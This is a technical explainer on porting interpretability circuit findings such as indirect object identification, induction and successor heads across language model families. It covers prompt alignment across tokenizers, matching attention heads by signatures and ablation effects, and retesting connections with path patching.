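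The choice affects only the results that are broken down by position. The study's main findings, about which heads write the comparison signal, come from patches at the last position, where the tokens match in all three families.

### How MIB builds prompts for several families

Mueller and colleagues had to solve these problems for Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and GPT-2 at once when they built the MIB benchmark. For IOI, they combined 43 sentence templates with 166 first names, 319 objects and 247 places. Only the names had to be single tokens in every model. Places such as "car dealership" span more than one token, so sentence length varies from pair to pair, but both sentences in a pair mention the same place and object, so their tokens still line up.

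The prompts for training, validation and the two test sets share no names, objects, places or templates. A circuit that works only for the names used to find it would therefore do badly on the test sets.

Each IOI prompt comes with eight fixed corrupted versions. The table gives the four basic ones, and the other four combine them. The dots stand for a few words about a visit to a car dealership, which are the same in every version.

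| Version | Sentence | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | After Nick and John …, Nick offered a nail to | John |
| Third name | After Nick and John …, Bob offered a nail to | none |
| New names | After Max and Fred …, Max offered a nail to | Fred |
| First two names swapped | After John and Nick …, Nick offered a nail to | John |
| Giver changed | After Nick and John …, John offered a nail to | Nick |

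Mueller and colleagues argue that the corrupted prompt largely defines the task. If it replaces the indirect object with a random name, the experiment measures how the model chooses the right name over a random one, rather than how it produces the right name at all. They therefore fix the prompt pairs in advance so that everyone who uses the benchmark tests the same contrast. They use the third-name version to locate circuits, and versions that swap the first two names or change the giver to locate variables. A port also needs to keep the source study's pairing. If the source study used a third name and the port changes the giver, a difference in the results may come from the prompts alone.

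Arithmetic was harder to standardize. The benchmark covers sums and differences of numbers with up to two digits, phrased in six ways. GPT-2 and Llama write each answer as one token, while Qwen and Gemma write it digit by digit. To measure accuracy in Qwen and Gemma, the researchers generated as many tokens as the right answer has digits and required an exact match, but this method gives no single pair of logits to compare. Their results for arithmetic circuits cover only Llama 3.1, which is also the only one of the four models that is accurate on the task and can answer in one token.

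Changing one digit can alter more than one step of the calculation. One corrupted version of "The sum of 27 and 64 is:" changes 27 to 24. The answer goes from 91 to 88, and the carry disappears because 4 + 4, unlike 7 + 4, does not exceed 9. The benchmark therefore has separate versions aimed at the ones digits, the tens digits and the carries.

One set of school science questions has no common token-level template, so the corrupted versions keep the content and change only the order of the options or their labels. These versions can help show how a model selects an option, but they are poorly suited to finding where it stores the relevant fact.

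### How filtering changes the task

Filtering the prompts so that they can be ported also narrows the claim they can test. Tokenizers tend to give whole tokens to strings that are frequent in the text they were built from, so a single-token filter keeps common names and drops rare ones. Each additional model family can only shorten the list of usable names. When a name is split into several tokens, the model has to combine them before it can detect whether the name occurred earlier, and it has to output the name over several steps. A prompt set without split names cannot show how the model does either.

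Filtering the numbers used in prompts can exclude whole types of problem. Mueller and colleagues limited subtraction to positive results so that answers would stay single tokens where possible. This left 17,400 training prompts for subtraction, about half the 34,400 for addition. A circuit found on these subtraction prompts doesn't show how the model produces a minus sign, because none of the answers are negative.

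Many studies, including Haklay and colleagues' work on IOI, also keep only the prompts that the model answers correctly. With the indirect object named first, GPT-2 small was right on 92.5% of prompts and Llama 3 8B on 71.7%, so the filter kept different subsets for the two models. The overlap could be anywhere from 64.2% to 71.7% of all prompts. If the prompts that Llama gets wrong share some feature, such as an unusual verb, the port compares GPT-2 on a broad task with Llama on an easier one. Running both models on the shared subset removes that difference, and running the source model on its full set as well shows how much the filter mattered.

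Sometimes researchers filter prompts to select the behavior they want to study. In a test of gender bias, Haklay and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B whom a pronoun refers to in sentences where the right answer goes against a stereotype. They kept only the prompts on which the model gave the stereotyped wrong answer, about 65% of one set, so the resulting circuit is for making that mistake. With a less biased target model, few prompts would pass the filter and be available to test the circuit.

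Rewriting the prompt altogether is the largest change. Bhardia and colleagues use a yes-or-no question that suits many tokenizers, and they chose it partly because they expected it to involve a more algorithmic mechanism than completing a year. That helps their study, but if someone uses the question to port the Greater-Than circuit from GPT-2 small to Llama 3, a negative result would not count against the original hypothesis, because the circuit can depend on the template even within one model. A closer substitute might end the sentence with "to the year 174", so that Llama's next token is a single digit. The model would then compare only the last digits of the years, and the source model would need a matching prompt.

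### Alternatives to single-token alignment

A researcher can keep multi-token answers by scoring the whole answer. The probability of an answer is the probability of its first token, times that of its second token given the first, and so on, which turns into a sum of logarithms:

log P(answer) = Σ log P(tokenᵢ | prompt, earlier answer tokens)

Gao and Gao sum the log probabilities of each label's tokens, then subtract the wrong label's total from the right label's. Of their invented labels, only "zorp" was not a single token in all three tokenizers, and this measure let them keep it. If a model gives the two tokens of the right label probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9, and gives a one-token wrong label 0.2, the difference is log(0.6 × 0.9) − log(0.2), or about 1.0 nats.

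A longer answer's score is the product of more probabilities, so it tends to be lower. The change in the margin under an intervention is therefore safer to compare across models than the margin itself. The method also doesn't align tokens within the prompt, so Gao and Gao still built pairs that match token for token outside the one span they changed.

Another option is to use only clean prompts. Seth and colleagues include two discovery methods that work this way, and their library can send data to those methods when no corrupted version exists. This avoids having to align clean and corrupted prompts but loses the controlled contrast between them, so the result is harder to compare with a source circuit found by patching.

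Where the words themselves vary in length, Haklay and colleagues propose span schemas. A schema divides every prompt into the same ordered list of labelled spans, each made of one or more consecutive tokens. In "The war lasted from 1453 to 14", the word "war" fills the span "Subject". In another prompt "Black Plague" fills it, and the two count as one position. The score of a connection e between spans is the sum of the scores of all the token-level connections e′ that it covers, averaged over the prompts x in the dataset D:

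g(e) = (1 / |D|) · Σₓ Σ g(e′), where e′ runs over the connections in prompt x that e covers

In the digit example, a span called "first number" would cover four tokens in Qwen and two in Llama 3. Each model would then get one score for the same piece of information. In tests on GPT-2 small and Llama 3 8B, circuits built with schemas reached high faithfulness at much smaller sizes than circuits that ignored position.

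Schemas align different pairs of prompts with one another, but each clean prompt must still line up with its own corrupted partner, because the underlying score compares their activations position by position. The spans must also come in the same order in every prompt, so IOI had to be split into two datasets according to which name comes first. Coarse spans also lose detail. On Greater-Than, small circuits were less faithful when the schema put all four digits of the starting year in one span than when it separated the first two digits from the last two.

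Writing and applying schemas by hand is slow, so Haklay and colleagues had a language model do it. They accepted a schema once the model could apply it to at least 80% of a sample of prompts, and accepted a labelled dataset if at least 90% of its prompts had every span present and in order. Human checks found that 81.5% to 100% of prompts were labelled correctly, depending on the dataset. The researchers kept the mislabelled prompts because they had no automatic way to find them.

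For IOI in Llama 3 8B, the automatic schemas gave slightly more faithful circuits than the schema people had designed around GPT-2 small. Haklay and colleagues suggest that the older schema may not suit the way the larger model handles the task. Porting a hypothesis therefore requires testing the division into spans as well, and a weak result with the source model's spans is a reason to try others.

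## How are attention heads matched between models?

Two heads in different models match if they play the same functional role. Researchers use two kinds of evidence to find such pairs, signatures and effects. A head's signature consists of the positions it attends to and what it would write if it attended to a given word. Its effect is the change it makes to the model's answer. Signatures are quick to compute for every head, but a head with the right signature may contribute nothing to the task. Measuring effects identifies which heads matter but not which role each one plays, so establishing a match requires both kinds of evidence.

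### Signatures

Three signatures need no task at all. The researcher draws a block of T random tokens from the target model's vocabulary and gives the model that block twice in a row. Because the tokens are random, the source and target models need no words in common. If A_h(i, j) is head h's attention from position i to position j, the scores that Tigges and colleagues use are:

- Previous-token score: the average of A_h(i, i − 1) over all positions after the first. This is the same as Trott's score for 1-back heads.
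- Duplicate-token score: the average of A_h(i, i − T) over the second block.
- Induction score: the average of A_h(i, i − T + 1) over the second block.

With T = 50, the token at position 60 first occurred at position 10. From position 60, a duplicate-token head attends to position 10, and an induction head attends to position 11, the one right after the first occurrence. Adding a start token shifts every position by one but doesn't change these distances.

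Other signatures come from task prompts. Attention by role measures how much of a head's attention goes to each meaningful part of the prompt, averaged over N prompts:

a_h(r) = (1 / N) · Σₓ Σ A_h(last, j), where j runs over the tokens that fill role r in prompt x

Gidi, Almudévar et al. (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, used this measure to study how models choose verb endings. They split each head's attention at the last position between the subject pronoun, the verb's infinitive and everything else, locating these parts separately for each tokenizer. This gives every head three numbers that add up to 1, however many tokens a word takes. They compared heads only between languages within the same model, but the same numbers would allow comparison between models. For indirect object identification (IOI), the roles would be the indirect object, the two mentions of the subject,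 and the rest.

What a head copies depends on two of its weight matrices, the value matrix W_V and the output matrix W_O, whose product is the output-value matrix W_OV. To compute a copying score, the researcher takes the model's vector x_t for a name t after the first MLP block and works out what the head would add to the logits if it attended only to that name:

logits = W_U · norm(W_OV · x_t)

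Here W_U is the matrix that turns the residual stream into logits, and norm is the model's final rescaling step. The copying score is the share of names whose own logit is among the five highest. Wang and colleagues used this test to confirm the name-mover heads in GPT-2 small. Because the score uses ranks, it doesn't depend on the typical size of a model's logits.

The succession score works in a similar way for successor heads, which raise the logit of the next item in a sequence, such as "Wednesday" after "Tuesday". It is the share of numbers, days and months for which the head raises the correct next item's logit more than that of any other item on the list.

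Copy-suppression heads, which lower the logit of an earlier word that the model is about to repeat, need a different test. Tigges and colleagues remove everything such a head does except this suppression and measure how far the model's predictions move (D_partial). They also measure the shift from mean-ablating the whole head (D_full). The score is 1 − D_partial / D_full, so a score near 1 means that suppression accounts for almost all of the head's effect on the model's predictions.

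Many newer models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of key and value weights. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) found that this produced many ties when ranking heads in Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct. A score based only on the shared weights is the same for every head in a group. The copying score can distinguish these heads because each has its own output weights.

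### Effects

A head's direct contribution is the amount it adds to the logit difference without going through any later component:

d_h = (u_right − u_wrong) · o_h / σ

Here o_h is the head's output at the last position, u_right and u_wrong are the directions in the residual stream that raise each answer's logit, and σ is the scale of the final rescaling step. The measure suits name-movers, which write the answer directly, but misses S-inhibition heads, which affect the answer mostly by changing where the name-movers attend.

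The ablation effect includes those indirect routes:

e_h = LD(intact model) − LD(model with h ablated)

LD is the average logit difference. A positive e_h means that the head helps. Logit differences vary in size between models, so comparisons should use e_h divided by the intact model's LD.

Gidi and colleagues measure the opposite intervention, restoring a head's clean output in a corrupted run:

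recovery_h = (LD(patched) − LD(corrupted)) / (LD(clean) − LD(corrupted))

This measure is already a share, so it needs no further scaling.

Heads with the same signature can improve performance in one model and reduce it in another. In GPT-2 small, copy-suppression heads reduce performance on IOI because they lower the score of the correct name. Tigges and colleagues found that in the Pythia models these heads improve performance because they lower the score of the wrong name. Both names already have high scores when the heads act, and the heads lower the score of whichever name has occurred more often. The heads can therefore be found in Pythia by searching for late heads that lower the scores of names the model is about to repeat, but not by searching for late heads that harm the answer.

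### The matching procedure

1. Score the source model again. Published labels may come from a different measure. When Yamagiwa and colleagues recomputed the duplicate-token scores in GPT-2 small, head 0.5 scored highest, and they used it in place of 0.10, which is on Wang and colleagues' list. They also found many more previous-token and induction heads than the original circuit names.

2. Compute a profile for every head in the target model, with all the signatures and effects that the hypothesis mentions.

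3. Rank the heads for each role, once by signature and once by effect. Choose the cut-off before looking at the target model, for example by finding a value that separates the known heads in the source model from the rest. Gidi and colleagues started from effects: they took the 20 heads with the largest patching effects in each condition and then examined where those heads attend.

4. Allow one-to-many matches. One name-mover in the source model may correspond to six in the target, each doing part of the work. A head can also have more than one role. Head 10.7 in GPT-2 small is a negative name-mover, but Yamagiwa and colleagues report that it has a high induction score too.

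5. Confirm the shortlist on fresh prompts, with new names and templates. In a model with 1,000 heads, the top score is partly luck, and it will usually fall on new data.

6. Compare the effect of the matched heads with a matched control. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (not the Wang of the IOI study), drew five random sets with the same number of heads in each layer as the set under test, and reported the median effect. The study also tracked the loss on ordinary text, which shows whether an ablation has simply damaged the model.

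Once one head in the target model has passed, its weights can help to find others. Yamagiwa and colleagues measured how much two heads in the same model read from or write to the same directions. On average, a pair of heads with the same IOI role had more overlap than a pair without a shared role about 81% of the time in GPT-2 small, 87% in BLOOM-560M, and 78% in Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct. The method can suggest candidates but can't confirm a match, because same-role pairs are so rare (15 of 10,296 for induction heads in GPT-2 small) that most of the highly ranked pairs don't share a role. It also works only within one model, since residual stream directions do not carry over to another.

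### An example where pattern and ablation disagree

Suppose a researcher looks for name-mover heads in a hypothetical model with 24 layers and an average logit difference of 3.0 on indirect object identification (IOI), and four heads stand out.

| Head | Attention to the unrepeated name | Copying score | Direct contribution | Drop when ablated alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.7 | 0.03 | 8% | 0.0 | 1.6 |
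| 18.2 | 0.72 | 96% | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| 19.9 | 0.65 | 10% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 20.5 | 0.41 | 93% | 0.3 | 0.0 |

Head 18.2 is the best candidate by attention pattern, but head 12.7 ranks first by ablation. Head 12.7 is wrong for this role because it hardly attends to the unrepeated name, doesn't copy names and adds nothing to the logits directly. Its effect must therefore pass through other components. If it attends to the second mention of the subject, it is a candidate for the S-inhibition role instead.

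Head 19.9 attends to the right name but doesn't copy it, so it is not a name-mover either. Ranking heads by attention alone would have put it second.

Head 18.2 contributes 1.4 to the logit difference, but removing it lowers the difference by only 0.1. To find out why, the researcher ablates 18.2 and measures the direct contributions of the other heads again. Suppose the contribution of 20.5 has risen from 0.3 to 1.6. This increase makes up for 1.3 of the missing 1.4, which explains the small drop. Ablating both heads together then lowers the logit difference by 1.7, compared with 0.1 for random pairs from the same layers. The researcher therefore matches the role to the pair, since 18.2 makes most of the pair's contribution in the intact model and 20.5 can take over when 18.2 is removed.

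If the joint ablation had reduced performance no more than the control did, the researcher could conclude only that the model contains heads that look like name-movers, not that those heads are necessary for this task.

### Matching roles across the Pythia models

Tigges and colleagues ran the main early test of role matching. They worked out the IOI circuit of Pythia-160M at the end of training, then checked whether the same roles explained the task at other points in training and in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. A head counted as filling a role only if it scored above 10% on that role's test and ablating it lowered the logit difference. For S-inhibition heads, removing the position information they carry also had to turn the name-movers' attention away from the indirect object and towards the subject.

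For each step of the algorithm, they then calculated how much of the total effect came from heads with the expected role:

share = Σ |effect of heads with the role| / Σ |effect of all heads|

The first share covers effects on the logits, which should come mostly from name-mover and copy-suppression heads. The second covers effects on the name-mover heads, which should come from S-inhibition heads. The third covers effects on the S-inhibition heads, which should come from induction and duplicate-token heads. The first share stayed above 70%, and the others were generally above 50%.

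These shares held steady while individual heads gained and lost their roles. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 became a name-mover after about 4 billion tokens of training and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* also does not list it among this model's name-movers. The main successor head, 5.9, lost its successor behaviour towards the end of training, just as 11.0 was gaining it.

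The roles also carried over to the larger models. The only difference is that the Pythia-160M circuit lacks duplicate-token heads, so its S-inhibition heads depend on induction heads for information about repeated tokens. Outside this circuit, Pythia-160M could still have a head that attends to repeated tokens without affecting IOI.

The evidence is better for the last step of the algorithm than for the first. To classify heads as induction or duplicate-token heads, Tigges and colleagues required only an above-average score and then checked the attention patterns manually. Many heads in any model score above average, so a share of 50% means little without a comparison with randomly chosen heads. The 10% threshold for name-movers is also low, since on Wang and colleagues' figures even an average head in GPT-2 small might pass it. Ordinary heads are excluded mainly because a name-mover must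 also have an effect. All the models come from one family and were trained on the same data, so the study can't show that the roles would carry over to another family.

### Head types that recur across families

Tests of single head types do cross families. The evidence for induction heads is the broadest. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* reports them in Qwen, Gemma, Llama and SmolLM models. Wang's 2026 study adds a measure of how much they matter. Each prompt is a start token, a block of 128 random tokens and an exact copy of that block. The induction gain is the drop in the model's average loss from the first block to the second:

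G = (average loss on block 1) − (average loss on block 2)

A model can't predict random tokens the first time they appear, so any gain when they repeat must come from copying. The effect of an ablation is the share of the gain it removes, 1 − G_ablated / G_intact. If the loss is 11 nats on the first block and 1 on the second, the gain is 10. If an ablation raises the loss on the second block to 7, the gain falls to 4, so the effect is 60%.

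In each model, Wang ablated the five heads with the strongest induction behaviour. Wang also ablated a larger group, chosen because its heads' weights suggest that they communicate closely. This group included at least four of the five heads. The table gives the share of the induction gain that each ablation removed.

| Model | Top five induction heads | Larger group (number of heads) | Random heads, matched to the larger group |
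|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 60.8% | 94.7% (30) | 2.9% |
| GPT-2 medium | 4.7% | 93.4% (47) | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 3.6% | 108.5% (184) | 20.3% |
| GPT-Neo 125M | 63.7% | 101.3% (32) | 97.1% |

(A share above 100% means that the model did worse on the second block than on the first.)

Removing five heads from GPT-Neo, a model from another developer, destroyed 63.7% of the gain, close to the 60.8% in GPT-2 small. But removing 32 largely random heads from the same layers destroyed 97.1%, so copying in GPT-Neo breaks down under almost any ablation of that size. The study gives no control for five heads, so the 63.7% could reflect either a real match or general fragility.

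Successor heads also recur across model families. Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, reported them in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2, in models from 31 million to 12 billion parameters. Tigges and colleagues wrote their own version of the succession score, because the original code was not public, and also found such heads in the Pythia models. Their result is a useful independent check of the signature, but in a family that Gould and colleagues had already covered.

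For retrieval heads, which copy a fact from somewhere in a long text, the signature already involves the model's output. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, hid a sentence in a long text and asked the model about it. A head's retrieval score is the share of the hidden sentence that it copies, where a word counts as copied if the model writes it while the head is attending most strongly to that word in the text. In four model families, fewer than 5% of heads had this role. Removing them made the models fail to find the sentence, while removing random other heads did not. This is more complete evidence than a signature alone because it includes an effect and a control. But it concerns the role in general and doesn't match particular heads across models.

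### Why a weak effect does not show that a role is absent

GPT-2 medium copies through many heads, and removing its top five induction heads destroyed only 4.7% of the gain. That was still more than double the damage from removing 47 random heads. Removing the group of 47 heads that includes those five destroyed 93.4% of the gain, and removing only the other 42 destroyed 75.4%. The small effect of removing five heads therefore doesn't show that the model barely uses induction heads.

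Removing a head can have a weak effect simply because other heads share its role. If ten heads contribute equally to a logit difference of 3.0, removing one lowers it by 0.3, which may be hard to tell from noise. This is more likely in larger models. Tigges and colleagues found that the number of components in the IOI circuit rises with model size (a correlation of 0.72), and they suggest that more heads take on the same role. Testing a fixed shortlist of five heads therefore covers a smaller part of the mechanism as the target model grows.

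Backup heads, as in the invented example, also hide the effect, because they start performing the role only after the ablation. In both cases the remedy is to ablate candidates together. The researcher can ablate the top 5, 10, 20 and 40 heads by signature and compare each set with its own matched control. If the damage increasingly exceeds the control's as the set grows, the role is present but spread across heads. Some heads have an effect only when ablated together, so the first few sets may show no effect.

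A claim that the role is absent needs more evidence. The target model must do the task, no head should reach the score that separates known heads from the rest in the source model, and intervening on even the larger sets of heads should harm performance no more than intervening on their controls. If some heads have the signature but intervening on any set of them has no effect, the narrower finding is that the heads exist but the model solves this task without them.

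## How are the connections between heads retested?

Matching heads by role does not show that they pass information to one another as the hypothesis claims. In the invented 24-layer model above, removing head 12.7 harmed indirect object identification (IOI), although the head copied no names. If 12.7 is an S-inhibition head, it should contribute to IOI by changing where the name-mover heads 18.2 and 20.5 attend, and path patching can test whether it does.

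### The path-patching algorithm

The version that Wang and colleagues used takes four runs of the model for each pair of prompts.

1. Choose a sender, one or more receivers, and the input through which the sender should affect them. Here the sender is 12.7, and the input is the query of 18.2 and 20.5 at the last position. Both name-movers are receivers because 20.5 can take over from 18.2.
2. Run the clean prompt and the corrupted prompt, and save all activations from both.
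3. Run the clean prompt again, but give the sender its output from the corrupted prompt. Hold every other head at its clean output, and let the MLP blocks and normalisation steps recompute. Record the queries that the receivers now form.
4. Run the clean prompt once more, changing only the receivers' queries to the recorded ones. Let everything after them recompute, and measure the logit difference.

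Wang and colleagues averaged the result over more than 200 pairs. Suppose that in the invented model the logit difference falls by 1.3, from 3.0 to 1.7, when the sender, head 12.7, acts through the name-movers' queries, and by less than 0.1 when it acts through their keys or values. Ablating head 12.7 lowered the difference by 1.6, so most of its effect seems to pass through the queries. The name-movers should also attend less to the unrepeated name in the final run.

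Holding the other heads fixed excludes indirect effects through them, such as head 12.7 changing a head in layer 15 that then changes head 18.2. The MLP blocks can still change, so a "direct" connection may pass through several of them. A port that also freezes the MLP blocks tests a narrower claim, so a weaker effect there would not count against the original claim.

The choice of input matters because changing a head's query or keys alters where it attends, while changing its values alters only what it copies. If head 12.7 affected the name-movers only through their values, the two roles would be connected, but the S-inhibition claim would still be wrong.

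### Searching backwards from the logits

Researchers usually don't know the senders in advance, so they start with the logits as the receiver, try every head as a sender, and then repeat the search with the heads they find as receivers. The table shows how this worked for IOI in GPT-2 small, using the sentence in which John gives Mary a drink.

| Receiver | Position | Senders with clear effects |
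|---|---|---|
| Logits | Last token | Name-movers 9.6, 9.9, 10.0; negative name-movers 10.7, 11.10 |
| Name-movers' queries | Last token | S-inhibition heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 |
| S-inhibition heads' values | Second "John" | Duplicate-token heads 0.1, 3.0; induction heads 5.5, 6.9 |
| Induction heads' keys | Token after the first "John" | Previous-token heads 2.2, 4.11 |

Wang and colleagues did not test the name-movers' values, which they had already explained with the copying test, or their keys, because a name early in the sentence probably carries little information about the task. A port should test both, since either reason may fail in the target model. For the S-inhibition heads, they tested all three inputs. The values mattered most, testing the keys revealed three more heads (0.10, 5.8 and 5.9), and the queries had no significant effect.

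A mistake early in the search carries through to later rounds. For example, if the target model has twelve name-mover heads and the researcher uses only three as receivers, the other nine still get clean queries, and the S-inhibition heads will look weak.

### Testing all the connections at once

An edge (a connection between two components) can be real while the full diagram of edges explains little. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, generalised the method to test a whole set of paths. They keep the original input on the paths that the hypothesis lists and feed every other path a different input. Then they calculate:

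proportion explained = 1 − (average change in the output) / (average change when no path is kept)

They applied this to induction heads in a small two-layer model without MLP blocks, on ordinary web text. In the standard account, an induction head takes its key from a previous-token head, and its query and value directly from the tokens at their positions. Tested separately, the value claim explained 64.1% of the induction heads' effect on the model's loss, the query claim 48.7% and the key claim 53.3%. Tested together, they explained only 28.2%. Some first-layer heads attend to their own position and so pass on a second copy of the token there. Adding these paths to the account raised the joint figure to 48.6%.

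Even the best-known circuit in the field scored well below 100% in the model where the researchers tested it. When porting a circuit, it is therefore more useful to compare the target model's score with the source model's score on the same diagram than with 100%.

### Parallel blocks and rotary positions in Pythia

Path patching uses hooks, points at which software can read or replace a model's internal values. A hook with the same name can refer to a different value in another model design.

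In GPT-2, the MLP block of each layer reads a residual stream that already contains the output of that layer's attention heads. *Pythia* (2023) reports that the Pythia models run the attention and MLP blocks in parallel, so both read the stream as it stood at the start of the layer. Pythia therefore has no edge from a head to the MLP block in its own layer, and no hook for the stream between the two blocks.

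The edges between heads also differ between GPT-2 and Pythia. In GPT-2, a head in layer 4 can affect a head in layer 5 through the layer 4 MLP block. In Pythia, the first MLP block that can carry the head's effect is in layer 5, so the effect can't reach another head through an MLP block until layer 6. A search for the receiving head at the same distance as in GPT-2 may therefore miss it.

GPT-2 and Pythia also handle position differently. GPT-2 adds a vector for each token's position to the residual stream at the start. Pythia uses rotary embeddings, which encode position with a rotation matrix (*Scavenging Hyena*, 2024) that acts on queries and keys. Wang and colleagues wanted to check whether duplicate-token heads copy information from GPT-2's position vectors, but ran out of time. Pythia has no such vectors, so its heads must get the position of the first "John" in some other way. Apparently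 they do, since Tigges and colleagues found S-inhibition heads in Pythia that carry position information.

### Shared keys and values

*Cracks in the Foundation* (2026) explains that grouped-query attention saves memory by having the heads in a group share keys and values. Each head still has its own query, so the edge from S-inhibition heads to the queries of name-movers keeps its meaning. But an edge from a previous-token head to "the key of induction head 5.5" becomes an edge to the key of every head that shares it. Edges to the values of S-inhibition heads change in the same way.

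Some software gives each query head its own copy of the shared key. Patching one copy isolates that head's part in the effect, while patching the shared key measures the effect on the whole group. The two results can differ a lot, so researchers should report which one they patched.

Most Gemma 4 models reuse the keys as values in their global attention layers, according to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026). In those layers, a sender head that changes a key also changes the value, unless the researcher patches separate copies.

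### Extra normalisation in Gemma 2

GPT-2 normalises the input of each attention and MLP block. Gemma 2 normalises the output as well, as its developers report in *Gemma 2* (2024). The formula in *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) shows what this does to a single head. Leaving out the learned weights, head h adds the following to the residual stream:

contribution of h = o_h / RMS(Σ o_k), summed over all heads k in the layer

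Here o_h is the head's raw output, and RMS is the root mean square, a measure of a vector's size. Each head's contribution therefore depends on the other heads in its layer. Suppose the summed output has an RMS of 2 and head A's raw output pushes the right answer up by 1.0, which becomes 0.5 after normalisation. If patching head B in the same layer raises the RMS to 4, head A's push falls to 0.25, although its raw output hasn't changed.

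Changing head B's output also changes the RMS, which rescales the other heads' contributions even when their outputs are held at their clean values. The researcher can freeze the RMS at its clean value, which is closer to the meaning of an edge in GPT-2, or let it change and count the rescaling as part of B's effect. The formula for a head's direct contribution to the logits must also account for the RMS.

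Gemma 2 also keeps its final logits between −30 and 30 by replacing each logit z with 30 · tanh(z / 30). Logits of 25 and 20 become about 20.5 and 17.5, so a difference of 5 shrinks to about 3. Head effects add up better if the researcher measures the logit difference before this step. The model also caps attention scores in a similar way, at 50.

These details change even within the family. Gemma 3 keeps both normalisations but replaces the caps with QK-norm, which normalises queries and keys (*Gemma 3 Technical Report*, 2025). With QK-norm, a sender head that only lengthens a query vector has no effect on attention, so patching before and after the normalisation can give different results.

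### IOI in GPT-2 medium

Merullo and colleagues ported the IOI circuit to GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers. The model scored the right name above the wrong one on all 1,000 of their prompts. In one prompt, Matthew and Robert enjoy themselves at a school, and the last words are "Robert gave a ring to". In their example of a corrupted prompt, Matthew becomes the giver. Wang and colleagues had substituted three unrelated names, so the two studies' effect sizes are not comparable.

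The backward search found the same chain of roles. Name-movers (Merullo and colleagues call them mover heads) include 14.14, 15.14, 16.15, 17.4, 18.5 and 19.15. Their queries depend on S-inhibition heads 12.3, 13.4 and a third head, which the paper gives as 13.13 in some places and 13.14 in others. The S-inhibition heads' values depend on duplicate-token and induction heads. Because there were many name-movers, Merullo and colleagues tried different subsets as receivers and saw no noticeable difference.

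Head 19.1 in GPT-2 medium had the largest single effect on the logit difference, and it works differently from its counterparts in GPT-2 small, the negative name-movers. Those heads lower the right name's score, whereas 19.1 attends to the second "Robert" and lowers that name's score, which helps the model. Its queries also depend mostly on different heads (16.0, 18.2 and 18.9) from the ones that the name-movers' queries depend on. A port that only checked for "a late head that lowers the scores of names" would have missed both differences.

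Merullo and colleagues also tested the link from S-inhibition heads to name-movers on another task. Each prompt lists three coloured objects and asks for the colour of one. GPT-2 medium normally got 49.6% right, but accuracy rose to 81.5% when the researchers forced the three S-inhibition heads to attend to the two wrong colours. When they did the same to head 19.1 as well, accuracy reached 93.7%, and the name-movers' attention to wrong colours fell by 8.7 percentage points on average. This is good evidence for the connection, because the researchers predicted the effect from IOI and found it on prompts where the S-inhibition heads normally give no useful signal. However, GPT-2 medium is only a larger model from the same family.

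### IOI in models trained on other languages

In *The Same But Different*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-2 small with CPM-distilled, a Chinese-only model of the same design and size. They used fifteen English templates, had ChatGPT translate the templates and names into Chinese, and asked native speakers to check the translations. GPT-2 small preferred the right name on 99.5% of prompts and CPM on 84.5%.

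Zhang and colleagues used path patching to find a similar circuit in CPM, with duplicate-token heads 1.8 and 4.2, induction heads 4.1 and 5.5, a single S-inhibition head, 7.0, and name-movers 8.9, 9.10 and 11.7. When they ablated 7.0, the name-movers promoted both names instead of favouring the right one. CPM has no negative name-movers, but head 11.2 lowers the score of the repeated name, using information it gets directly from the duplicate-token heads rather than through the S-inhibition head.

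The main chain therefore appeared in a model trained on a different corpus in a different language. This is stronger evidence than the GPT-2 medium result, but because the two models share a design, the comparison can't show whether the chain would appear in a different architecture.

BLOOM-560M, a multilingual model from another family, preferred the right name on 100% of English prompts and 95% of Chinese ones. Zhang and colleagues used path patching and found largely the same heads in both languages, with the same roles as in GPT-2 small. They also measured how often each head contributed strongly to the residual stream, a method that needs no corrupted prompts. These frequencies had a correlation of 0.72 between English and Chinese IOI, compared with 0.48 between English IOI and an English past-tense task. The correlations concern heads within one model, so they don't test whether the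 connections match those in GPT-2 small.

Some published role labels also conflict with the connections those roles require. BLOOM's six listed S-inhibition heads include 21.2 and 22.3, but its last name-movers are in layer 21. A head can't change the query of a head in its own layer or an earlier one, so neither 21.2 nor 22.3 can change a name-mover's query, as an S-inhibition head must. The list for Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct has the same problem with 21.0 and 22.8. The other S-inhibition heads on both lists are in earlier layers than at least some of the name-movers, so they could have the right connections, but researchers porting the circuit should confirm each edge before reusing a label.

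Another limit of path patching is that it detects only what differs between the two prompts. For the past-tense task, Zhang and colleagues used pairs of prompts that call for the same verb in different tenses. In Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, path patching gave the highest ranks to heads 19.4 and 19.5, which promote past-tense words in general. Heads 21.3, 21.4 and 21.13, which promote the particular verb, ranked lower because both prompts in a pair need that verb. Yet ablating them pushed the correct past-tense verb down the model's ranking by about 142 places on average. A port that uses a new contrast may therefore find different heads in the same circuit.

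### Number comparison in six models

Bhardia and colleagues also looked for the heads that their six models use to answer questions such as "Is 1987 > 1923?". They patched each head's clean output at the last position into the corrupted run and measured how much of the gap between the two runs this closed. The last column of the table shows the top head's score divided by the sum of that model's ten highest published scores.

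| Model | Accuracy | Top head | Second head | Top head's share of the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 99.8% | 17.1 (0.317) | 17.11 (0.277) | 21% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 99.8% | 24.5 (0.371) | 24.7 (0.204) | 43% |
| Qwen3 4B | 99.7% | 22.5 (0.332) | 23.0 (0.168) | 32% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.7% | 18.15 (0.217) | 20.1 (0.126) | 21% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 98.1% | 15.4 (0.232) | 13.21 (0.090) | 34% |
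| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 99.8% | 25.8 (0.083) | 38.14 (0.070) | 16% |

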